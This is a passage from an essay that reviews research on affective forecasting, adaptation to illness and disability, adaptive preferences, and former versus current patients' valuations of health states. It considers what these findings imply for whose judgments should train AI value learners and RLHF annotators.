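In a typical experiment on impact bias, participants imagine an event and answer a question such as "In general, how happy will you feel?" After the event, researchers ask participants how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people misread the first question. Someone who has just imagined her candidate losing an election may take it to mean "How will you feel about the loss?" The researchers would then be comparing her predicted feelings about the loss with her general mood afterward.

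One study surveyed 394 students before and after Barack Obama beat John McCain in the 2008 American presidential election. Their predictions were almost the same whether the question was about their happiness in general or their happiness about Obama's victory. McCain's supporters predicted about 3 on a scale from 1 to 9 for both. One to three days after the election, the McCain supporters who rated their general happiness were much happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations. Those who rated their happiness about the result were about as unhappy as they had predicted. In a follow-up with different students, at least three-quarters of those asked the general question said they took it to be about the election.

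Careful questioning reduced the error but did not remove it. Before an exam, some students answered two extra questions, one about how they would feel about their grade and one about whether it would affect their overall mood. Most students then got a lower grade than they had expected. Those who had answered only the usual question had underestimated their later happiness by 1.94 points out of 9, while those who had also answered the extra questions had underestimated it by 0.63.

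Levine and colleagues also combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. People overestimated their future feelings by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers later asked how happy they were in general. When the questions were about the event itself, the difference was 0.37 after a delay and −0.01 immediately after the event.

Gilbert and his long-standing collaborator Timothy Wilson replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They accused Levine and colleagues of leaving out contrary studies, misclassifying others, pooling conditions that were meant to have opposite effects, and getting the direction of some results wrong. With Wilson and Gilbert's changes, the figure for delayed questions about the event rose from 0.37 to 0.53. The figure for immediate questions rose from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

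Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered that delayed general questions still produced the largest error under either side's coding. They also ran an experiment on one of the disputed points, whether two minutes counts as a delay. People who read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death predicted how bad the full article would make them feel, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Others read the full article. Those who rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, not reliably different from the prediction. Those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. The prediction was therefore fairly accurate for immediate feelings but much too high for feelings two minutes later.

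Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their everyday mood, but they dispute whether people also overestimate how they will feel while thinking about the event. Levine and colleagues seem to be right that the wording of the question inflates the usual measurements of this bias, since their experiments varied the question and kept the event the same. Wilson and Gilbert's corrections make it doubtful that predictions of feelings about an event are free of bias. Later preliminary findings by Lench and Levine, described in a grant summary on Grantome, follow the same pattern. People overestimated how often and how long they would feel an emotion but predicted its intensity far more accurately.

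This criticism mostly does not apply to the dialysis result. Riis and colleagues asked what percentage of a week people would spend in each mood, which is hard to mistake for a question about how they would feel when thinking about dialysis. In their meta-analysis, Levine and colleagues list an effect of only 0.15 for the dialysis study, whereas Riis and colleagues report a gap of 1.7 standard deviations between healthy people's predictions and patients' recorded mood. The smaller figure may come from participants' estimates of their own typical week, which were nearly right and did not involve imagining an illness.

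An average error is also a poor measure of how well forecasts predict differences between people. On that question, Levine and colleagues cite a separate meta-analysis, Mathieu and Gosling's *The accuracy or inaccuracy of affective forecasts* (2012), which found a mean correlation of 0.28 between predicted and actual feelings across 16 studies. At that correlation, predictions account for about 8% of the variation in actual feelings. People who expect to feel worse than others tend to be right, but the tendency is weak.

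### Which errors an annotator shares

Most of these errors also apply to outcomes other than illness, such as when an annotator compares two answers about emigrating at sixty. She reads a few lines about a life, notices what would be different in it, and is more likely to picture the farewell party than an ordinary day four years later. Researchers have measured impact bias with elections, exams and football matches, so it isn't limited to medical outcomes.

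People also neglect adaptation in general, but the size of the resulting error depends on the outcome. If people never get used to a condition, an annotator who assumes that they won't is right. Riis and colleagues accept that such conditions exist, though they think people overestimate how many there are. The error of about one point for dialysis therefore can't be used to estimate the error for emigration, or even for another illness. The error can also run in the other direction. In the answers that Powell and colleagues showed their focus groups, the public underestimated the harm of mental health problems. People expect too much of good outcomes, and National Geographic gives winning a prize and starting a new relationship as examples. Annotators may therefore favour answers that recommend pursuing a gain and mark down answers that recommend accepting a loss.

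Patients remembered their week accurately and healthy people did not, but this difference may depend on illness. Riis and colleagues suspect that coping with hardship had taught the patients to notice what was good. A developer who recruits people who have emigrated therefore can't assume that their memories are as accurate as the patients'.

Annotators should do best on outcomes that are short and hold a person's attention, such as a wedding speech or a visit to the dentist, because most of what they have to predict is the person's feeling about the event. They should do worst on lasting conditions that people stop noticing, such as a long commute. A question like "Which advice would make this person happier?" doesn't specify when the person would be happier. An annotator may answer it by predicting how the person would feel when thinking about the outcome, and that feeling can matter. Levine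 and colleagues point out that years after losing a child, parents may be in much the same everyday mood as before, yet no one would tell them that they could let their other children play in traffic.

Annotators face a further difficulty because they usually judge on behalf of somebody else. Pollmann and Finkenauer's *Empathic forecasting* (2009) compares people's guesses about another person's feelings with that person's own prediction and with what that person later felt. The guesses were closer to the prediction than to the actual feeling. A developer who checks annotators' ratings by asking users whether they like the advice will therefore tend to find agreement, whether or not the advice is good. If a man asks a chatbot about an operation, and he and the annotators all prefer the answer that recommends it, they may agree only because none of them has lived with the result.

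## How can people who have lived an outcome misjudge it?

A man who has used a wheelchair for ten years knows things that annotators can only guess at, but his report can mislead too. Suppose he rates his life at 70 out of 100 but would have rated it at 40 in the month after his accident. He may have built a much better life since then. He may also have stopped noticing what he lost, stopped wanting it, or begun to mean something different by 70. Someone who sees only the two ratings can't tell which of these happened.

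### Eight kinds of adaptation

In *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, Menzel and colleagues (2002) asked whether adaptation makes patients' ratings a morally questionable guide to spending. They distinguished eight kinds of adaptation and thought the answer depended on the kind.

| Kind | Example | Does a higher rating report a better life? |
|---|---|---|
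| New skills | A blind woman learns Braille | Yes |
| Changed activities | A paralysed cyclist takes up wheelchair exercise | Yes, if it serves the same goal about as well |
| Changed goals | He loses interest in sport and takes up teaching | Yes by his new goals, perhaps not by his old ones |
| Changed idea of health | A deaf woman stops regarding deafness as ill health | Only if the new idea is an insight |
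| Stoicism | A man lets his happiness depend only on what he can achieve | He does feel better, but the loss remains |
| Lowered expectations | A woman accepts less as her lot | She may feel better, but the loss remains |
| Denial | A patient refuses to believe how ill he is | His mood may be good, but his belief is false |
| Forgetting full health | A woman no longer knows what life without pain is like | Her mood may be good, but she can't compare it with health |

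New skills and changed activities are hard to object to. The cyclist still wants and gets exercise, so an outsider who pictures him sitting at home has the facts wrong. Changed goals are harder to assess, because the outcome can be judged by what he wanted before or by what he wants now, and neither standard is a mistake.

Writers disagree about whether stoicism is a reason to trust patients or the public. Helgesson and colleagues list it as an argument for each, and they illustrate both arguments with the same sentence from Menzel and colleagues. A stoic who says he feels well is telling the truth, but if he would feel equally well with one more disability or one fewer, his feelings are little help in comparing those two conditions.

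People can misjudge an illness they live with because denial helps them cope. In *A qualitative study of living with the burden from heart failure treatment*, many patients described ignoring their illness for a while to manage everyday life, and some did so deliberately. Such a patient can report accurately that he had a good week, but his answer to a time trade-off question would be much less reliable, because he would be valuing a milder illness than the one he has.

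Apparent acceptance can also be resignation. Six people in *Experiences of moderate-to-severe demoralization syndrome among patients receiving maintenance hemodialysis* seemed to accept their treatment, but told interviewers that they had no choice and expected little from the future. The researchers were studying demoralised patients, so these six cases don't show how common resignation is, and they don't contradict Riis and colleagues' finding of good moods among dialysis patients. They do show that the choice of question matters. All six might have answered yes to "Have you accepted your treatment?", but repeated questions about their mood would probably have revealed how powerless they felt.

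Dialysis patients in Riis and colleagues' study overestimated how good their mood would have been without kidney disease. If they had forgotten what full health is like, we would expect them to underestimate what they were missing. But this is a single result about mood, and it provides little evidence about someone who has been ill since childhood.

According to Jølstad's *Adaptation and illness severity* (2023), Menzel and colleagues would disregard adaptation through denial, forgetting or lowered expectations when distributing resources. Jølstad objects that even these kinds of adaptation reduce suffering. If two people are equally poor but only one is miserable, most of us would say that person is worse off, however the other came to be happy. Jølstad accepts that adaptation can still be bad for a person overall, because things other than suffering can also make a life go badly.

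This seems right, so a developer shouldn't discard a report just because the person adapted in an unwelcome way. The report may be good evidence of how she feels but poor evidence of what she has lost. Menzel and colleagues likewise concluded that nobody should rely only on patients or only on imagined judgments, and that if the public makes the final decision, it must first understand what patients say.

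### Would people be content whatever the life was like?

The strongest argument against trusting people who have lived an outcome applies even if they get every fact about their lives right. The philosopher Jon Elster introduced it with the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox bases its opinion on the height of the vine rather than the taste of the grapes. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when a person has come to want only what is available.

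The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. People who have always had little may learn to be content with little, so a government that measured need by discontent would give them the least. It also couldn't distinguish a poor person who is miserable for lack of basic goods from a rich person who is equally miserable for lack of champagne. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument about women who grow up without education or property and come to accept it. She proposed judging how well people's lives go by what they can do and be, instead of by how satisfied they are.

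Suppose 80% of people in a good condition come to say they are content, and so do 80% of people in a bad condition they can't escape. A woman's report that she is content is then no evidence of which condition she is in, and hearing the same from a thousand others doesn't help. A value learner that treated contentment as success would conclude that anything people can't escape is fine, even if its own advice had closed off the alternatives.

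The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replied that when critics use this argument against disabled people, they assume what they set out to prove. Barnes defends the view that a disability makes a person different but does not in itself make them worse off. Everyone fits their preferences to their circumstances. A father who would not exchange his children for any others has done this too, and nobody discounts his opinion. Critics discount a disabled man's contentment because they have already decided that his condition is bad, though his testimony is part of the evidence on that question. People who disapprove of homosexuality could use the same reasoning to dismiss anyone who says he is glad to be gay.

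Jølstad describes an argument by the philosopher Polly Mitchell that adapting to illness mostly does not involve adaptive preferences, and that we should be careful not to deny patients' testimony. Outsiders' preferences are also shaped by experience, since people who prize walking have usually grown up able to walk.

Barnes's reply shows that we can't dismiss everyone who is content with a condition they have lived. But some reasons for doubting a particular report still hold, because they don't depend on a prior view of the condition. A person may deny facts that anyone could check, or may stop preferring their situation as soon as the alternative becomes available, as the fox presumably would if someone lowered the vine.

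People also don't become equally content with every condition. Jølstad cites evidence that people find it hard to adapt to chronic pain and to some mental illnesses. If 80% of people in good conditions were content but only 40% in bad ones, a report of contentment would double the odds that the condition was good. Contentment is therefore some evidence, at least about suffering, but it doesn't settle whether a contented person is missing something valuable.

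### When the same number means something else

Scale recalibration is a change in what a person means by a point on a rating scale. Suppose quality of life comes in units from 0 to 10, and a woman's life is at 6 units. On a survey, she takes 100 to mean the best life anyone could have, which is 10 units, so she rates her life at 60. Some years later she has lung disease, and she takes 100 to mean the best life for someone with lungs like hers, which is 8 units. If her life is still at 6 units, she will now rate it at 75, and a researcher will record an improvement that never happened. If the disease has reduced her life to 4.5 units, she will rate it at 56, so she will seem to have lost 4 points instead of the 15 she would have lost on her old scale.

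A person who stretches the scale in this way should rate everything else higher too, and keep her ratings in the same order. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues used this to test for recalibration in *Are They Really That Happy?* (2008). They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate 25 conditions from 0 to 100. The conditions ranged from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, and included descriptions of both diseases.

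Patients with diabetes or lung disease ranked their own disease higher among the 25 conditions than people with neither disease did. Yet all three groups gave about the same average rating across the conditions and used about the same range of the scale. People with diabetes also rated lung disease at 54.8, close to the 54.4 it got from people with neither disease. Differences in how the groups used the scale can't explain this pattern, so the patients did think better of their own disease than outsiders did.

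The ranking covered only conditions that the researchers had described. People with lung disease rated their own quality of life in a separate question, and recalibration could have raised their average of 73.0. Lacey and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which older adults rated their own health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health for someone their age than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the label was just "perfect health", they apparently used the standard for their own age. People do recalibrate when a label is vague enough to allow it, and a developer can prevent some of this by defining the ends of the scale.

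People with neither disease rated their own quality of life at 82.7. Compared with that, insiders' ratings imply that lung disease lowers quality of life by about 10 points, while outsiders' rating of the description implies a loss of about 28. Even if recalibration makes the insiders' loss look a few points smaller than it is, the two estimates are far apart.

### How completely do people recover?

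Studies that follow the same people for years mostly find that life satisfaction only partly recovers after a disability begins. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) used a British survey that asked the same people every year to rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. It counted people as disabled only if they were unable to work. Among 61 people with five consecutive years of answers, satisfaction averaged about 4.8 before the disability, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two years later, so they had regained a little over a third of what they lost.

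In a larger analysis, Oswald and Powdthavee compared disabled people with themselves in other years. Moderate disability lowered satisfaction by about 0.41 points at first and 0.20 after three years. Severe disability, which left people unable to do at least one everyday activity such as climbing stairs, lowered it by 0.60 at first and 0.41 after three years. People therefore recovered about half of the loss from moderate disability and a third of the loss from severe disability.

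Using the same British survey and a similar German one, the psychologist Richard Lucas found in 2007 that becoming disabled lowered people's happiness by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and that they regained little of it. He followed 679 Germans for an average of more than seven years afterwards. Oswald and Powdthavee suspect that his result differs from theirs because of the statistical method. They also found no recovery when they used a model closer to Lucas's, which also compares different people with one another. If the people who had been disabled longest were less satisfied to begin with, such a comparison would make long disability look worse than it is. Comparing people only with themselves avoids that problem, which is a reason to prefer the estimates of partial recovery, but Oswald and Powdthavee say they could not resolve all the differences.

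*Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (Stockel, 2023) studied 9,543 people in a British survey who developed a lasting illness or disability. Their life satisfaction and their ratings of their own health both fell sharply and then, as in earlier work, partly recovered, but life satisfaction recovered more. If denial were the main reason life satisfaction recovers, we would expect health ratings to recover just as much. These people seem to have become more satisfied while still regarding themselves as unwell.

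The averages hide large differences. Pagán-Rodríguez (2010), in *Onset of disability and life satisfaction*, found that working-age German men who became disabled eventually became as satisfied with life as men who had not. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) followed 307 people who became disabled and found that, after four years, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied than moderately disagreeable ones. Among the studies reviewed in *Life Satisfaction After Burn Injury*, one group had returned to its earlier level of satisfaction after 18 months, while another still had not after 20 years.

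The result also depends on when measurement starts. According to *Trajectories of physical, mental health and health satisfaction*, a British study of people with arthritis, satisfaction with health began to fall two years before diagnosis. It then rose by 0.05 points a year for three years and levelled off. A developer who collected reports only from diagnosis onwards would see the small rise and miss the larger fall before it.

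Reports from people who have lived an outcome should therefore include the date. A newly disabled person's rating may describe that year accurately but predict her next ten years poorly.

### When insiders rate a condition lower, or cannot rate it

Depression and dementia show why it would be a mistake for a developer to conclude from this that insiders' ratings are generally somewhat too high and should be lowered.

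In *Do individuals with and without depression value depression differently?*, Papageorgiou, Vermeulen and colleagues (2015) asked 1,268 Dutch adults to value descriptions of depression by time trade-off. A questionnaire identified 200 of them as depressed. This group valued mild depression at 0.693, compared with 0.776 for everyone else. They also valued moderate and severe depression about 0.055 lower, but differences of that size could have been due to chance.

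The depressed participants may have known better how bad mild depression is, or their illness may have made them judge it too harshly. Papageorgiou and colleagues checked whether perfectionism, low self-compassion, stigma or several other attitudes explained the gap, and none did, though the study may have been too small to tell. Depression can also weaken the wish to go on living, so in a time trade-off a depressed person may give up years of life easily for reasons unrelated to the description in front of her.

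Depression and chronic pain may be hard to adapt to because they keep drawing people's attention, whereas people normally stop attending to a situation that stays the same. Jølstad quotes this explanation from Kahneman and proposes treating ease of adaptation as a feature of each illness, judged for patients as a group. A value learner would likewise have to estimate adaptation separately for each outcome, since using the same correction for all insiders would move some ratings in the wrong direction.

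Dementia also raises the problem of whether people who have it can answer. In *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* (Rowen, Mulhern and colleagues, 2015), 71 people with mild dementia and 78 members of the public valued the same eight described states. The people with dementia gave every state a lower value than the public did. They valued the worst state at −0.023, slightly worse than being dead, while the public valued it at 0.190. Carers, who valued a slightly different set of states, also gave lower values than the public, and their gap with the public was larger for the worst state (0.049 against 0.370).

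Part of the gap may come from the descriptions, which mentioned things like worrying about forgetting recent events. The interviewers didn't tell the public that the survey was about dementia, so members of the public may have imagined an anxious, forgetful person, while patients and carers imagined the disease they knew.

Only people with mild dementia took part, and some still struggled with the interview. Of the 93 patients who agreed to be interviewed and seemed able to manage it, 19 had to stop because of tiredness, misunderstanding or distress, and three could not take part on the day. Interviewers had doubts about whether the person had understood the task in 13% of the completed patient interviews, compared with 1% of those with the public. In another study that Rowen and colleagues cite, 48% of people with dementia reported full health on the EQ-5D health questionnaire. For severe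 dementia, a developer would usually have to ask a carer, who has watched the condition closely but not lived it.

### Who is missing from the reports

Surveys of insiders only include people who are alive, well enough to reply and still in contact with the researchers. If five of ten people with a disability rate their satisfaction at 3 and the other five rate it at 5, the average is 4. If three of the less satisfied people then die or go into hospital, the average among the remaining seven rises to 4.4. That rise can look like adaptation, even though all seven answered accurately and none of them became more satisfied.

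Oswald and Powdthavee checked whether people who were doing badly tended to drop out of the survey. Neither people who had just become disabled nor less satisfied people were significantly more likely to leave the next year. That is reassuring, but it covers only one year at a time. They also limited the analysis to people who had stayed throughout, to make sure that people who took part only briefly were not driving the result. The estimated recovery from severe disability then rose from about a third to more than 60%, but we would also expect a higher figure if people who were doing badly tended to drop out.

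Reports from people who have lived an outcome are probably a worse guide for others when people choose that outcome and can leave it. The current members of a religious community, for example, are the people who wanted to join and then wanted to stay. Their reports may all be true and still be a poor guide for someone deciding whether to join. A developer could also ask former members, though their memories have problems too.

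People who have lived an outcome may also slant their answers on purpose. A health economist can often work out which way a patient would gain from exaggerating, because the answer is used in a known formula. The motives of people whose reports train a chatbot are harder to guess. A member of a community may want recruits, and an emigrant who gave up a good job to move may not want to admit that moving was a mistake.

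### Error, changed values or a changed scale

Some of the rise in the wheelchair user's rating from 40 to 70 may reflect real improvement in his life. Perhaps he has learned to drive an adapted car and found work he likes. A value learner that marked his rating down for this would repeat the outsiders' mistake. The rest of the rise could have three causes, and a value learner should respond differently to each. Health researchers often use the term *response shift* for both a change in a person's values and a change in how the person uses the scale. Lacey and colleagues object that this mixes true adaptation with measurement error.

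People who live with a condition may be wrong about it. They may think it is milder than it is, or not know that a treatment exists. Facts can show that they are mistaken, and a value learner should give less weight to the part of their rating that rests on the mistake. Such errors can also make a rating too low, as when a depressed woman is certain that she will never recover.

His values may have changed, so that he knows all the facts but cares less about walking than he used to. If so, no fact can show that he is wrong, and a value learner that changed his answer to match his old values, or the public's, would be choosing those values over his present ones. There is a strong case for using his present values to advise him. It is much less clear that they should guide advice to someone who has just had the same accident and still cares about walking as much as he once did.

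Or he may be using the scale differently, in which case the developer needs to convert his number or avoid numbers. For example, when an annotator in RLHF picks the better of two answers, it doesn't matter how she would use a scale, as it would if she rated each answer out of five or 100.

In *Just Get on with It*, a study of older women with osteoarthritis, one woman said it was important to lower her expectations of what she could do, because otherwise she would always be disappointed. A woman who says this may underestimate what a new hip would do for her, may no longer want to go dancing, or may now call a day good that she would once have called average. Her rating alone would not show which of the three is true, but an interviewer could find out by asking what she thinks surgery would achieve, what she would give up to dance again, and how yesterday compares with particular days before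 the arthritis.

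## Can people who have known both conditions settle the matter?

Outsiders may misjudge a condition because they haven't lived it, and insiders may misjudge it because they have adapted to it, so it seems sensible to ask people who have lived both with and without it. John Stuart Mill proposed such a test for pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both clearly prefer it, and not out of a sense of duty. If the judges disagree, the majority decides, and the verdict is final. Mill is best known for using the test to rank kinds of pleasure, but Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, points out that he relied on the same judges to measure amounts.

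Mill's test is an attractive rule for choosing whom to trust because it doesn't assume that either condition is better. It is also easy to apply, since a developer can ask annotators, for example, whether they have lived in both a city and a village. Living in one of the conditions isn't enough to qualify someone as a judge. A man who went deaf at forty can compare deafness with hearing, but a woman born deaf is no more competent to do so than her hearing neighbour, because she has never known hearing.

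Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed poetry later give it up for cruder pleasures. He argued that they had already lost the capacity for the better pleasure, and he accepted as judges only people who could still enjoy both equally. Few people who have been ill meet that standard. Someone who has been ill for ten years may have forgotten what health is like, and someone who has recovered may have lost the habits that made the illness bearable.

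### From an experienced judge to an ideal adviser

Most people choosing between two lives have lived neither. Several philosophers, including Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, therefore replaced Mill's real judges with an imaginary one. On their theories, what is good for a woman is roughly what she would want if she fully understood, in imagination as well as intellect, every way her life could go. Railton asks what this informed self would want for the actual woman, which may differ from what she would want for herself. Someone who knows everything has no use for a map, but she would want her ignorant self to carry one. Critics call the informed self an *ideal adviser*.

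Coherent extrapolated volition, a well-known proposal for AI, closely resembles these theories. It would have an AI system act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the philosophical debate, Gwern observes that objections to ideal advisers may therefore apply to the proposal too.

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that no adviser could know every life well enough to compare them. Suppose a man is deciding whether to join a strict religious community. An adviser who has only read about the community lacks whatever can be learned only by living there. Another adviser might live each possible life in turn, but if he has already been a surgeon in a city, he can't find out what it is like to live in the community and know nothing else. If he had lived in the community first, the city would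 have seemed different, so his verdict may depend on which life he lived first.

Sobel also considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and regains all the memories at the end. The order of the lives then no longer matters, but the adviser may remember judging the same life differently from different points of view and have no neutral way to combine those judgments.

Gwern replies that the argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake. In his thesis, Stephen Campbell accepts a rough ranking of lives, much as people accept that they can't compare flavours of ice cream precisely. Anton Tupa argues in his that an adviser could judge a life without taking up its point of view, because knowing what something is like is different from knowing how good it is. If so, an outsider with all the facts would be at no disadvantage, but getting all the facts across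 is hard. The healthy people in Riis and colleagues' study had a fair account of life on dialysis and still predicted the wrong mood.

The philosopher Connie Rosati made two further objections in 1995, and Norlin (1995) explains them with simple examples in a review of her article. A tactless woman who lacks empathy upsets her friends by listing their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, and so may want her to stop. But she doesn't share the adviser's concern, and it is unclear why that concern should determine what is good for her. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

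Rosati's other objection is that some choices change the person who would judge them. Unlike choosing peach ice cream over liquorice, choosing a life of close attention to other people over one of stubborn insensitivity changes a person's tastes. An adviser who fully appreciated both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no settled character on which to base a preference.

Norlin thinks this shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that the objections apply only to an adviser who knows everything, so they don't rule out a theory based on what a person would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing. That standard is also more realistic for a value learner, which can look for better-informed people but will never find one who knows everything.

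A comment on Gwern's outline quotes the philosopher David Enoch on why we should want better-informed judges. We change the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong. By the same reasoning, consulting informed people obviously makes sense when they are witnesses to something that is true whatever they say, but it needs a further argument if an outcome is good only because people prefer it.

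### When the outcome changes the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the problem its best-known form in *Transformative Experience* (2014). A *transformative experience* teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and changes what they care about. In one of Paul's examples, you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, love it and would never go back. But the change may have given them the tastes that make them love it, and you don't have those tastes yet. Paul thinks having a child can be like this, and suggests that people decide by asking whether they want to discover the new life and who they would become.

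Someone who can't imagine parenthood can still learn from surveys how satisfied parents are, which partly makes up for the lack of knowledge. The change in values is harder to deal with. In Gilbert's experiment, a stranger's report helped women predict how much they would enjoy a speed date, but a five-minute date hardly changed what they valued. A parent's report might predict equally well how a childless woman would feel as a mother, but she couldn't learn from it how much the preferences she would have as a mother should count now.

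In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group making a joint decision. Each self puts a value on each option, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted average of these values.

Suppose a woman now values a life with a child at 4 out of 10 and a life without one at 7. If she has a child, her later self will value that life at 9. If she doesn't, her later self will value the childless life at 7. The calculation below leaves out her past selves.

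| Option | Present self | Later self, if she chooses it | Average with equal weights | Average with 70% weight on the later self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Stay childless | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With equal weights she should stay childless. The options tie when her later self gets 60% of the weight, and above that she should have a child. Past selves can get weight too. She might think she owes something to her twenty-five-year-old self, who turned down a job abroad to start a family. Pettigrew leaves people much freedom in setting the weights.

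The averages mean something only if all the selves use the same scale. If motherhood makes her more generous with high numbers, her 9 may describe a life that she would now call a 7. The method also favours outcomes that cause people to like them. A drug that left its users delighted with anything would earn a 10 from every later self. She could refuse to give much weight to a self that a drug had created, but her reason would have to come from outside the formula.

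Even so, the formula draws attention to an easily missed choice about how much weight to give people's present and later selves. Training a value learner only on reports from people who have experienced an outcome in effect gives all the weight to later selves, while training it only on the preferences people have beforehand gives all the weight to present selves. Both extremes are hard to justify when the outcome changes what people care about.

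### Former patients and current patients

Illness offers a practical test of Mill's idea, because some people recover. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 people who had been given a colostomy. Surgeons had since reversed it in 100 of them, restoring normal bowel function. All 195 valued life with a colostomy by time trade-off, as did 567 members of the public recruited online. Former patients valued it much lower than current patients did, and about the same as people who had never had one. A *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* of colorectal cancer lists a gap of 0.20 between former and current patients, equivalent to two years of life out of ten.

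Nearly all of these patients should qualify as judges under Mill's test, since they had lived both with a colostomy and without one. They also seem to agree on which is better. Loewenstein and Ubel report that current patients would typically give up 15% of their remaining life to be rid of the colostomy. But current and former patients disagree about how much better normal bowel function is. Mill's test can rank two conditions even when the judges disagree about the size of the difference, but a health service needs the size to calculate QALYs, and the man asking a chatbot about his operation needs to know it too. A majority vote wouldn't help, because the result would depend on how many former and current patients the researchers had recruited.

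There are several explanations for the disagreement, and they differ on which group a value learner should believe.

**Former patients may misremember their condition.** Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients inferred what life with a colostomy must have been like, using a theory of how colostomies affect people, more than they recalled it. That would explain why their answers resembled the public's. In *Bias adjustment and the nature of health-state utility*, Menzel (2020) adds that relief at being cured may make people forget how well they had adapted. Because they chose the treatment, they may also want it to have been a good decision. Menzel offers both explanations as possibilities that nobody has properly tested.

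**Current patients may have forgotten what good health is like.** The philosopher Nir Eyal takes this view in *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* (2020). Eyal asks why, if life on dialysis is so good, people who come off it after many years suddenly think it was so bad. Former patients have known good health more recently, so they may be better able to judge what they lost to the illness.

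**Former patients may never have adapted.** *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed 71 people after surgery to create a colostomy or a similar opening from the small intestine. Thirty knew it was permanent, and 41 expected that surgeons could reverse it. They rated their lives from 0 to 10 one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital. The two groups had similar symptoms, but the average rating rose from 5.57 to 6.89 among people with a permanent opening and fell from 5.80 to 5.29 among the others. People who expect a condition to end may put off getting used to it.

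The former patients in the earlier survey had all had a reversible colostomy, so this suggests that many of them may have remembered accurately that life with it was bad. But the evidence is thin. Only 33 people could be compared from beginning to end, and the researchers excluded ratings that people gave after a reversal. The 14 people left in the reversible group at six months were therefore still waiting for an operation that others had already had, and the wait itself could have made them unhappy.

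The same thing could happen outside medicine. An emigrant who always meant to go home may never have settled into life abroad. Her low opinion of it could be accurate about her own years there but wrong for someone who moves permanently.

**Patients and the public may be judging a condition from different starting points.** According to Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from their present position, and a loss usually matters more to them than a gain of the same size. A healthy person sees a colostomy as a loss, while someone who has one sees normal bowel function as a gain. *It must be awful for them* uses this theory to suggest that the two groups may differ in perspective, without either simply overrating or underrating the condition. A former patient is healthy again, so her answer should move towards the public's even if her memory is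 perfect.

Eyal proposes to correct for bias in current patients' ratings by dividing them by the ratio of current to former patients' ratings. If current patients rate a condition at 0.80 and former patients rate it at 0.60, the ratio is 1.33, so a rating of 0.90 for a similar condition would fall to about 0.68. The formula gives strange results for some conditions. A mild condition rated 0.98 would fall to about 0.74, making the loss from full health 13 times as large. A condition rated −0.10, which is worse than being dead, would rise to −0.075, though the correction is supposed to lower ratings. Eyal would apply each ratio only to similar conditions, which should help with the mild condition. Mosquera (2021) also finds that the formula has counterintuitive results.

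Eyal would extend the correction to some incurable conditions by using a ratio from similar curable ones. Menzel objects to applying the correction to incurable conditions because people who have them will probably never become former patients, so it would replace their view of their lives with the view of people who don't exist. This objection seems right for decisions about these patients' own care. Even for curable conditions, Menzel sees no obvious reason to prefer former patients' judgments unless later judgments are generally better than earlier ones.

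### Survivors of thyroid cancer

Former patients don't always agree with the public. Carlisle, Kowalski and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer*, asked 72 survivors of thyroid cancer and 70 members of the public to value ten descriptions of life with a small, slow-growing tumour. The descriptions covered treatments from monitoring to removal of the whole thyroid, and six included a complication or progression of the cancer. Survivors valued all ten more highly. After adjustment for age, sex and income, the average gap was 0.044, or about five months of life out of ten years.

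This may only look like the opposite of the colostomy result, because many of the survivors had not returned to their old condition. Among the 48 with available medical records, 83% had lost the whole thyroid and 94% took replacement hormones after surgery. The survivors may be more like people living with a colostomy than people whose colostomy has been reversed. Their cancers had also typically been more advanced than those in the descriptions, so a small tumour might have seemed mild to them by comparison.

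The gap is also uncertain. The researchers had planned for 94 people in each group but stopped after a check at 70 showed a significant difference, and stopping early for that reason tends to exaggerate a result. Only about one in seven of the people they contacted in the general population or through hospital records took part. Carlisle and colleagues acknowledge that the groups differed in other ways and mention a Quebec study that found the reverse, with the public giving the same descriptions higher values than patients with breast or colorectal cancer did.

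### Asking the same person before, during and after

When current patients, former patients and the public disagree, the cause may be their different experiences, or the groups may have differed from the start. Asking the same person repeatedly can separate these two explanations, which look identical in a comparison of groups.

Suppose a woman has a colostomy for a year and, while she has it, rates her quality of life from 0 to 100. After the reversal, a researcher asks her to recall that rating, and then asks how many years of life she would give up to avoid having a colostomy again. She would give up a lot. Comparing her original rating with the one she recalls helps to explain why.

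| Explanation | Her rating at the time | The rating she later recalls |
|---|---|---|
| She remembers badly | 70 | 45 |
| She never adapted | 45 | 45 |
| Her values or starting point changed | 70 | 70 |

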